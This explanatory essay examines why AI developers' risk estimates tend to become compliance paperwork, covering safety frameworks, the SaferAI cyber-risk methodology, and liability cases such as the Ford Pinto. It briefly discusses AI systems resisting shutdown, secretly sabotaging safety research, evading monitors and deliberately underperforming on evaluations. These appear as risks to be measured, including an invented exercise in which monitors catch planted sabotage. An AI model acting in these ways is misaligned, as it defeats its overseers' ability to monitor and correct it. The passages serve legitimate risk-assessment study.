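# Why risk quantification inside AI developers tends to decay into compliance paperwork

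## What a risk estimate is, and how to tell when it has become paperwork

Risk quantification inside companies that build large general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, means putting a number on the chance that those models will cause severe harm. The harms they consider include an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and an AI system that acts against its operators and resists shutdown. A safety team tests each model, considers its safeguards and writes up its conclusions, and executives decide what to do with them. Critics of similar work in banking, engineering and corporate audit have long argued that staff tend to keep producing risk documents after those documents have stopped reflecting how large the risk is.

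### Measuring a model and estimating a harm

Most large developers work from a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which use capability thresholds, levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards or other action. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

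The team may test the model by setting it exam questions in virology, having it attack a practice network, or running a trial in which some novices work with the model and others work without it. These tests measure ability, whereas a risk estimate states the probability, or a range of probabilities, that a defined harm will occur within a defined period. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks, because harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attempt and how well their targets defend themselves. For example, a model could answer every virology question correctly and do no damage if nobody with access to it wanted a weapon.

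Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) makes the same distinction between two types of document the company publishes. A system card accompanies each new model and mostly describes what the model can do. In a risk report, published periodically, a developer states and defends its view of the current level of risk, taking safeguards into account.

Other industries put limits on risk itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite the American aviation rule that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. They sketch an AI equivalent: a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. For now, they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, and to use risk estimates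 to help set them, because capabilities are easier to evaluate and estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable.

Somebody still has to work out how ability turns into harm in order to decide how much ability is too much. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down for not explicitly linking its thresholds to that definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that without a concrete harm scenario behind the threshold, a company has trouble justifying any particular level of safeguard.

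### What makes an estimate honest

An honest risk estimate is the probability the assessors believe based on the evidence, reported with its uncertainty and not adjusted because of the consequences of reporting it. Suppose a team believes the chance of some harm next year is about 3%, and knows that any figure above 2% will delay a launch. Reporting 1.9% to avoid the delay would be dishonest, even if 1.9% is closer to the truth.

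Accuracy is separate from honesty and is usually measured by calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 10% chance, for example, should happen about one time in ten. A team can be honest but badly calibrated, as most beginners at forecasting are. Judging calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and severe harms are too rare to provide them.

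Readers outside the team need more than a bare number. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that people assume an expert's probability comes from a well-understood procedure, like a rain forecast or the odds of surviving surgery. A sincere guess can therefore mislead them. The statement should include the basis for the estimate and what would change it. The table compares an invented estimate that includes both with an invented vague one.

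| | Well-formed estimate | Vague estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage, in which the attackers used the company's model for an essential step | "Cyber misuse" |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | None |
| Probability | 0.5% to 3%, best guess 1% | "Very low" |
| Evidence | Records of past attacks on this scale; the model finished four of the ten stages of a practice attack; eight outside specialists gave figures from 0.2% to 6% | "Extensive testing" |
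| What would change it | Above 3% if a model finishes all ten stages unaided; below 0.5% if new safeguards stop professional testers for six months | Nothing stated |

Even with a range as wide as 0.5% to 3%, someone who believes the chance is 20% can see how far their estimate is from the stated one. Two people who privately think the chance is one in ten and one in a million could both agree to "very low". That phrase also lacks a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert forecasts of a catastrophe involving AI of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and an undated "very low" could refer to either.

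### Four tests for decay

A risk document has decayed into paperwork when people keep producing it after it has stopped affecting decisions or changing in response to evidence. Because this decay happens over time, it shows more in the document's history than in its text. A reader can check for it by asking four questions.

1. Could the result have changed a decision?
2. Has the result moved with the evidence?
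3. Could a critic use the document to show that someone was wrong?
4. Do the people who decide use it?

A risk estimate can change a decision only if the decision is still open when the estimate arrives. If a company has announced its launch date and nobody can name a finding that would have changed it, the assessment was a formality, however good the work. Many estimates that could have changed a decision go unread, so it also matters whether the executives had the document in time, questioned it, and referred to it when they explained their decision.

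Comparing versions of an estimate shows whether the result has moved. A rating that stays the same for two years is unremarkable if nothing relevant has happened, but suspicious if the models have become far stronger. Ratings in words can move too. Anthropic raised one of its own from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 after cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). The comparison only works if the question stays the same. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026) records a reworded threshold for automated AI research in April and a revised one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Both changes may well be improvements, but anyone comparing ratings from before and after them has to check that the question is still the same.

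*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a risk threshold be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed it. A risk estimate should likewise be specific enough that two strangers with the written estimate and a year's worth of news could agree on whether it was wrong, either about what happened or in a step of the reasoning.

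### Three invented documents

The first company's risk register fails all four tests. A risk register is a table of an organisation's identified risks, usually with a score for likelihood and impact, an owner and a planned response. One row reads "Biological misuse: likelihood 2, impact 5, continue monitoring". The row hasn't changed in six quarters, during which the company released two much stronger models. Each quarter an employee changes the date and files the table a week after the launch review. Nobody has defined a likelihood of 2, so no event could contradict the score.

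At another company, the safety team reissues the cyberattack estimate from the table above a year later, with new dates. In the meantime, a newer model has finished all ten stages of the practice attack unaided, which the team had said would push the figure above 3%. The range still reads 0.5% to 3%, and the launch committee receives it two days after the launch. The document is as numerical and well laid out as before, but it fails three of the four tests. It passes the other because a critic can show the team wrong by holding it to its own trigger, which is a good reason for writing triggers down.

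The hard case is an estimate with no probability in it. Suppose a team has to judge whether a model used inside the company could secretly tamper with safety research. It has no past cases to count, and its members' private guesses range from one in a thousand to one in five. The team writes that serious tampering is "unlikely", on the grounds that the model cannot carry out a long plan without visible mistakes and that the company's monitoring catches most attempts. To test the second claim, colleagues plant twenty acts of sabotage. The team writes down in advance that catching fewer than fourteen would refute the claim, and the monitors catch seventeen. When the test is repeated six months later with a stronger model, they catch eleven. The team replaces "unlikely" with "we cannot rule this out", and the research director withdraws the model's permission to edit training code without human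 review.

This document passes because it changed a decision, its conclusions changed when the evidence did, anyone could rerun the sabotage exercise, and the director plainly used it. It is not a risk estimate, since it gives no probability and nobody can check the calibration of "unlikely". One could fairly complain that the team should have published its private guesses, despite their wide spread, because the director would then have learned that one colleague put the chance at one in five. Leaving them out made the document less informative, but it did not make it paperwork.

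Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August takes roughly this form. It sets out numbered claims with ratings such as "somewhat unlikely", followed by a section on limitations. Outsiders can also find fault with arguments made in words. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, arguing that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reported new concerns serious enough to affect what decisions the case could support.

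### Lying, not knowing, and complying

A risk estimate can become paperwork without anyone lying. The document may contain no false sentence, and everyone who signs it may believe it. Someone who lies about the risk believes it is 5% and writes 0.5%, often because the document matters and a higher figure would stop the launch.

A team can also admit that it cannot produce a number without its risk work having decayed into paperwork. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control over an AI system has no relevant historical data, that harms such as discrimination are hard to express as estimates of any kind, and that a numerical score can create a false sense of precision. Whether the admission leads to extra work is a better sign of decay. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had come to require more subjective judgement than it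 would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A sentence about immature science that staff copy from one year's report into the next suggests that the admission has become paperwork.

A document that exists only because the law requires it can also work well. Suppose the law requires a company to confirm before each release that no single person can copy the model's files. An engineer runs the check and finds two contractors who can, so the company delays the release until they no longer can, which may prevent a theft. A requirement to estimate risk is, by comparison, easier to meet with little work. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, accepts anything from a probability distribution to a one-word score such as "moderate", so a company can comply with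 either a working assessment or one that has become paperwork.

### The argument in premises

The argument that risk estimates tend to decay runs as follows.

1. Honest estimates are costly to produce. Where data are thin, assessors depend on formal questioning of experts, which Jackson and colleagues describe as expensive and slow. People who know both AI and the relevant field of harm are scarce.
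2. Honest estimates are costly to hold. A company that writes 3% has handed its critics, its regulators and its own launch committee a reason to act. It exposes itself to what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls secondary risk, the blame or liability that may fall on those responsible for handling a harm, as distinct from the harm itself.
3. Low estimates of rare harms are hard to refute. If the true chance is 3% a year and the company writes 0.1%, about 97 years in every hundred will pass without an event to contradict it.
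4. Outsiders can check documents more easily than probabilities. An auditor can confirm that a report exists, came out on time and covers the required headings. To establish that 0.1% should have been 3%, the auditor would have to redo the work with the company's data.

Therefore effort drifts from estimates towards documents.

A risk estimate can become paperwork without anyone intending it. A safety team has limited hours, and an hour spent making the report more complete earns visible credit, while an hour spent on the estimate may produce a wider range or a more awkward number. Tying decisions to the estimate can make matters worse, because risk thresholds may reward artificially low figures, as Koessler and colleagues warn. The most important cause is probably that the estimates are hard to refute. If severe harms were common enough for outsiders to score forecasts every year, a company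 that understated its risks would soon stand out, and the drawbacks of honest work would matter much less.

The conclusion is about a tendency, so a single risk report can't prove or refute it. Evidence against it would include risk documents that kept passing the four tests for years, in organisations under commercial pressure and for harms that almost never happen. It would also count against the conclusion if a company raised a published estimate before an accident forced it to, and accepted the consequences. The same is true if the teams with the heaviest reporting duties made the most careful estimates, because that would mean writing reports does not take time away from estimating.

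A rival explanation for vague ratings is that nobody yet knows how to do better. We could test the two explanations once estimating becomes easy, which may already be happening. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which a group of leading language models automatically forecasts the probability of catastrophic events. According to the dashboard, the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Easier forecasting should start to bring numbers into developers' reports if lack of know-how has kept them out, but the ratings will stay in words if the reason is the disadvantages of having a number.

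## What it takes to produce an honest estimate of harm from an AI model

The first premise, that honest estimates take a lot of work to produce, is fairly easy to check because one group has published how it makes them. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a six-step method for estimating harm from AI in numbers. They adapted it from probabilistic risk assessment, long used in the nuclear industry, which breaks an accident into chains of events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger team applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

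### From a scenario to a baseline

The team first chooses attack scenarios, each defined by who carries out the attack, whom it hits and how. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, far too many to study. The researchers favoured types of attack that had happened before and dropped near-duplicates, attacks that AI would barely help, and implausible pairings, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded defence targets. They kept nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state that steals designs from an arms manufacturer.

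They then break each scenario into four parameters: how many groups attempt the attack, how many attempts each group makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. An attack has several steps, and the team assumes that failure at any step ends it. To get the chance of success, the team estimates the probability of completing each step given that the attacker has completed the one before, then multiplies these probabilities.

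The third step is to set a baseline value for every parameter, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. The team drew on police and government reports, security companies' statistics and past cases, and asked an outside specialist to review each scenario. To test whether such reviews catch errors, it sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though he was only one reviewer.

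In the scenario of extortion against small and medium-sized firms, the baseline success rates for six of the steps are 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and about 30%. Their product is 3.3%, though the chance that the whole attack succeeds may be somewhat lower because this list may omit steps that nearly always succeed. The remaining inputs here are invented round numbers. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $500,000, the 2,000 attempts lead to about 66 successes and $33 million of damage a year.

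### From a test score to a sum of money

The fourth step ties the parameters to benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which anyone can score an AI model. The team used Cybench, a set of security puzzles with the fastest human team's time for each, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team sorted the tasks by difficulty so that it could ask what attackers would achieve with an AI that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at harder ones.

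Real AI models can fail easy tasks and still solve harder ones. The team ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best system for which it had results had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To place that system on the scale, the team added up those ranks, which gives 113, and then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed below 113. That gave 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105. The team therefore treated the system as able to solve the fourteen easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

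No data connect a benchmark score to a criminal's success rate, so the fifth step relies on expert judgement. The team ran a version of a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each parameter and each level of AI ability, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Asking for confidence separately is meant to reduce the usual tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

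Suppose the experts judge that an AI model would raise the first five success rates in the example to 70%, 60%, 75%, 70% and 85%, and leave the last unchanged. They also expect it to attract 20 more groups and to let each group make 30 attempts a year. These figures are also invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
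| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Successful attacks per year | 66 | 202 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $33 million | $101 million |

Damage triples although no single input rises by more than half, because the increases multiply. The result also needs a range. An expert who thinks each group could make anywhere from 20 to 60 attempts gets a total between $67 million and $202 million from that uncertainty alone. The sixth step combines all such uncertainties by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this until the totals form a distribution.

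The output is an average, so it doesn't give the probability of a severe harm. Two hundred attacks a year costing half a million dollars each and one attack per decade costing a billion both average $100 million a year, but a company worried about catastrophes would be interested only in the second. Murray and colleagues accept in the cyber paper that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, and that rare, very large losses need to be modelled separately.

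### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The nine worked on a single scenario, the extortion of smaller firms. Each expert estimated ten parameters at five levels of AI ability and gave reasons for all 50 estimates. The experts then met in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and afterward each went through the 50 estimates again.

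Many of the disagreements at the workshop were more about criminals than software. Some experts expected AI to bring in new groups, while others thought the real barrier to entry was reputation, which AI cannot supply. Some expected many more attempts because the technical work takes most of the time, while others doubted that gangs would want so much attention. The experts were least sure whether an AI that is very good at programming would also be better at negotiating a ransom, which neither benchmark tests.

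One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as people might if they suspected they had missed something. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38.

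For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come from simulated experts. The team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five characters, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. They asked one human specialist to look for implausible answers. A second round did not improve the estimates, so the team dropped it.

Both groups worked on the extortion scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the figures were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. A small number of very high totals also pulled the average of the humans' distribution above the middle half of the results. Both findings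 suggest that an honest range for this one well-documented type of crime would be very wide, and it would be wider still for more capable AI, where the human estimates spread out further.

With AI as capable as the best in October 2025, expected damage came out above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in the amateur's invoice fraud. It came out below the baseline in the other two, extortion of large firms and espionage by a state. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the team noticed that the experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed the high values and lowered the average. At least some of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how a language model fills in a confidence interval. The team advises against using the exact numbers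 for decisions.

### What the work costs

Expert time is the largest requirement the two papers describe. Murray and colleagues put it at up to a month of part-time work per expert per scenario. If the panel of nine had covered all nine scenarios one after another, the work could have taken nine months, and developers release new models more often than that. A company would also need scenarios for biological weapons and loss of control. Murray and colleagues expect people who know both AI and biology to be harder to find than people who know both AI and cybersecurity.

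The methodology paper describes one less demanding version by Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI with three probabilities: that an AI has a capability, that somebody misuses it, and that harm follows. They place the results in broad bands instead of precise figures. A team could do this much faster, but it would learn less about which step in the chain matters.

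Trials with human subjects could replace some of the guesswork with measurement. In these trials, researchers compare how people perform a task with and without an AI model's help. They need many qualified participants, and the results apply only to the model tested, so they soon go out of date. Researchers also can't run trials on some kinds of attackers, such as a state's best hackers, because they can't recruit them. Ziosi and colleagues add that realistic tests in areas related to national security may themselves pose security risks.

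Secrecy makes the estimates worse as well as more expensive. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so published figures for the same quantity can differ widely. Estimates on the most dangerous subjects are also risky to publish. A detailed model of the steps in a biological attack would show readers which step is hardest, so a responsible team would have to withhold it from most of the critics who could correct it.

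The estimates also go out of date. "Current AI" in the cyber paper means the AI of October 2025. Linking the estimates to benchmarks is supposed to address this, since a company could run a new model on the same tasks and use the results to update the risk estimate without reconvening the experts. This would save considerable work, but it stops working once models can solve all the tasks. The baseline also goes out of date, because ransom payments and criminals' methods change from year to year.

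A developer would need to account for more factors before using the result. The nine scenarios assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so they leave out the developer's own safeguards. The paper suggests multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gets past those safeguards, but somebody has to estimate that probability too. The scenarios also leave out any improvement in defences, including defences that use AI.

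### Objections to the numbers

Estimating each step in a chain may not produce a better answer than asking experts for the total. Murray and colleagues concede that an expert judging whether a state's hackers would get into a network draws on many routes without listing them, while a chain always omits some. Experts may also have different routes in mind when they estimate separate steps, in which case the combined figure describes no attack that could take place. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when dividing it further would add more error than it removes. They still prefer a chain to a single judgement because it shows which steps AI affects most and where better evidence would help. To test whether the extra work changes the answer, a developer could ask a second panel for the total directly, which might take an afternoon.

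A more basic objection is that nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, contrast AI with medicine, where a regulator worried about liver damage from a new drug knows what liver damage looks like and mainly needs to know how often it will occur. They argue that the list of possible disasters from advanced AI is incomplete, and that people tend to assume the worst event so far is the worst that could happen. SaferAI's choice of scenarios is open to this criticism because it favours kinds of attack that have happened before. The methodology paper defends this choice on the grounds that entirely new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That may be reasonable for fraud and extortion, but it is much less reassuring for loss of control over an AI system,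 which has no precedent.

Carpenter and colleagues still support putting numbers on risk. They propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes, that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and that both keep repeating the exercise. As a precedent, the US government's terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a specified street corner in Atlanta. Repeating such exercises adds to the list of imagined disasters but never completes it, so even if every estimate were right, their sum would be a minimum for the total risk. SaferAI's researchers also give no total, because they had to narrow their scenarios before experts could estimate them.

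A range can also be too narrow, because its ends usually reflect doubts about the numbers in the chain and leave out the possibility that the chain itself is wrong. Suppose a team's chain gives a probability of 0.5% to 3%, with a best guess of 1%. The team also thinks there is a 10% chance it has missed the main route to harm, in which case the probability would be about 20%. Its overall probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, nearly three times its best guess and almost at the top of its range.

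SaferAI's method has this weakness. For simplicity, it sets the probability of success by any unlisted route to zero. It also treats the results of AI tests as accurate. SaferAI acknowledges that if an AI were more capable than the tests showed, either because the testers did too little or because the AI deliberately underperformed, that one error could outweigh every other uncertainty in the calculation. An honest team can include a term for the chance that its chain is wrong, as in the example, but it will have little to base that term on.

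The main defence offered for publishing numbers is that experts can then see where they disagree. Someone who finds the $101 million in the table absurd has to say which row is wrong. If two critics accept everything except the number of attempts per group, they know what evidence to look for. The team also has a reason to re-examine its estimates if a scenario predicts ten times the damage and the following year's crime figures do not change.

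This is a good argument for publishing numbers so that others can criticize them, but a weaker one for using them to approve a launch. The paper makes only limited claims about that use and recommends its results for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to work on first. If a paper advises against using its estimate in a decision and a company puts it in a launch review anyway, the estimate would fail the first test for decay, because it could not have changed the outcome.

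### How much of the decay cost can explain

Estimates that a team can defend to outsiders take scarce people months of work, cover only a few scenarios and must be updated regularly. Under a deadline, a safety team could easily decide to spend its time on something else. The amount of work involved is therefore a good explanation for why such estimates are rare, late and limited to the best-documented harms.

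The effort required does not explain why companies would leave out estimates of uncertainty that are easy to produce. A team that calls sabotage "unlikely," for example, could collect its members' guesses in an afternoon and report their spread in one sentence. A team that leaves out that sentence is probably worried about how people will react to it.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers either, since a non-profit and its outside collaborators managed to produce nine scenarios, however rough. If cost were the whole explanation, companies would probably skip the estimate and say so, rather than keep producing a document that looks like an estimate but no longer works as one.

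## What an honest number costs the people who hold it

Staff have some reason to worry about how people will react to a number. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a speeding drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind and six people in it were severely burned. The plaintiffs' lawyers had a 1973 GM memo in which an engineer valued a life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters. The trial judge later cut the award to $1.09 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fix car design before lawsuit*.

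*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes this case and several like it against Ford, Chrysler and GM. These cases are the best-documented support for the second premise, that a high estimate on file can hurt its owner even when it is right.

### How mock jurors treated companies that had done the sums

Kip Viscusi, an economist, wanted to know whether jurors in such cases were punishing the decision or the analysis behind it. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), he gave 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of a story about fatal car accidents. In the main versions, a safer electrical design would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. The company kept the old design, people died, and a court awarded the families $800,000 in compensation. The participants read standard jury instructions and decided whether to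 award punitive damages as well, and how much. Viscusi later ran a follow-up experiment with 206 people.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it believed any risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued a life at $800,000, as the court had | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the car safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
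| An analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| An analysis, plus evidence that similar ones had led to safer designs (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's practice faced ten times the penalty of the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests that participants started from the value the company had placed on a life and chose a higher figure to send a message.

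These results only partly support the premise. The company that had done no analysis still faced punitive damages from 85% of participants, so ignorance made the penalty smaller but not much less likely. Viscusi also varied the price the company put on a life while keeping the expected number of deaths constant. His results therefore show that weighing deaths against money in writing is expensive, but they show less about recording a bare probability such as "3% next year". Every company in the experiment had also decided against the safer design, so the experiment did not test how participants would treat a company that had found a danger and fixed it.

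In another of Viscusi's experiments, which comes closer to the harms that AI developers worry about, an airline declines to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. In one version the fault has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $15,000 of damage, and in another it has a 1 in a million chance of causing $1.5 billion of losses, including 290 deaths. The expected loss is $1,500 in every version. Under the Hand test, a common test in American law named after the judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss. The repair would have cost more, so by that test the airline was not negligent.

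Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, recounts that 84% of mock jurors wanted punitive damages against an airline even though the probability of the accident was one in a million. The share was 74% to 78% when only property was lost and 95% to 96% when people died. Of about 90 judges who read the same stories, some 30% favoured punitive damages overall, and 69% did in the version with 290 deaths. Even a correct estimate of the probability gave the airline little protection once the accident had happened. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi likewise found that jurors strayed furthest from the negligence rules when the probability was low and the loss large.

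Feigenson objects to calling these verdicts errors. Jurors may think that a company should do everything practicable to prevent a foreseeable death, and the law does not require them to reason like economists. That is a reasonable defence of juries, but the company pays either way. His more relevant objection is that real juries award punitive damages far less often than mock ones. In a study of 74 American counties between 1988 and 1990, real juries awarded them in 4.5% of civil trials that reached a verdict, and in 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won. Feigenson also notes that ExxonMobil paid for part of the mock-jury research, though he judges the work on its merits. The percentages in the table are best read as comparisons between companies rather than forecasts of what a court would do.

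### The Pinto memorandum

The most famous document of this kind is a Ford analysis about fuel fires. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford had waited eight years to make the Pinto safer because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed that acting sooner would not pay. The story spread widely enough that the psychologist Robert MacCoun repeated it in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi's experiment.

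Ford's staff did write such an analysis in 1973, but they wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car safety regulator, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. They estimated that the rule would cost $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million for American vehicles of all makes, and bring about $50 million of benefits from fewer deaths, injuries and burnt vehicles. The analysis covered fires after rollovers, not the fires after rear-end collisions for which the Pinto was notorious. According to WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*, which summarises research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, it did not mention the cost of lawsuits. Viscusi traces Ford's figure of $200,000 for a death to typical court awards, while Schwartz traces it to the regulator.

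The best-known Pinto lawsuit arose from a crash in May 1972, before the analysis existed. Lilly Gray was driving a Pinto that stalled, and another car hit it from behind. She died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. Viscusi writes that lawyers used the rollover analysis in court to portray Ford as callous.

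Correcting the story does not clear Ford. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal based its account of what managers knew on other evidence. Ford's crash tests at 21 miles per hour had punctured the Pinto's tank. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank in a collision like Grimshaw's. A report that managers discussed in April 1971 recommended waiting from 1974 to 1976 to fit protective devices costing $4 to $8 a car. The delay would save $20.9 million across Ford's range.

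The case suggests that keeping records can hurt a company in two ways. The crash tests and the 1971 report hurt Ford because they showed that it knew about a specific danger and had put off a cheap remedy, and evidence ought to have that effect. The rollover analysis hurt Ford because a table that weighs lives against dollars looks damning whatever it is about. An AI developer with nothing to hide would still have reason to fear the second kind of damage, because its risk estimate for one model could reappear years later in a lawsuit about another.

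### Fewer words, fewer findings

GM seems to have responded to this danger by controlling what its staff wrote. In a confidential memo, it told them to avoid "judgment words" in reports and presentations. These included "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "dangerous", "serious" and "safety". An engineer who followed the memo could still report a dangerous part, but had to describe it without those words.

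GM meanwhile had a faulty ignition switch in several models that could stop the airbags from working in a crash. Officials classed the fault as a matter of "convenience". According to its chief executive, GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, and it did not begin one until 2014. Viscusi found several estimates of the cost of repairs but none of the number of people who would die without them. He multiplied the 13 deaths GM then acknowledged by the government's value of $9.1 million per life and got $118 million, so the recall was worth making even on that low count. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation scheme had accepted 50 death claims.

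Viscusi thinks fear of litigation helped create this culture, after juries had used GM's earlier analyses against the company. He calls this a reasonable hypothesis and says nobody has established the link. GM's managers may have had other reasons for keeping quiet, including the cost of a recall.

Former Meta employees have described something similar in social science. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers, which led to hearings in Congress. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had since restricted research into children's safety in virtual reality. They and other whistleblowers alleged that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies. They said lawyers also advised researchers to avoid words such as "illegal" and to involve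 the legal department so that attorney-client privilege would cover their work. Meta called the allegations nonsense based on selectively leaked documents. It said its virtual reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can approve many studies and still control what they contain. The whistleblowers chose their examples, and Meta's total doesn't show how many studies its lawyers changed. If the allegations are true, the leak made Meta's later research less candid, although the leaked findings had been useful to the public.

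### What it costs the person who writes it

People who produce an estimate have less to fear from a lawsuit than their company does, but they can put their careers at risk. Harley Copp, the executive in charge of Ford's crash tests, testified in the Grimshaw case that Ford forced him to retire early because he had spoken out about safety. Ford said the reasons were unexplained absences and poor work.

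Dismissals are rare, and an employer can discourage honest estimates without dismissing anyone. In "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast modelled a manager who pays an employee to find something out but can check the answer only against a private impression of the truth. The employee therefore earns more by guessing that impression and shifting the answer towards it. Stronger rewards make the employee work harder but also increase the temptation to agree with the manager, so the firm has to trade effort against honesty.

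Suppose the head of research at an AI company thinks a harm has a 0.5% chance of happening, and an analyst's evidence suggests 3%. Because the harm is so rare, events are unlikely to show which estimate is closer before the analyst's next performance review. That review will depend on how sensible 3% sounds to someone who believes 0.5%. An analyst who expects this may report 1% without being told to, and may even come to believe it.

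California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law would help someone in Copp's position, but it would do much less for an analyst whose estimates are always higher than the manager's and whose promotion comes a year late.

### A reporting choice in numbers

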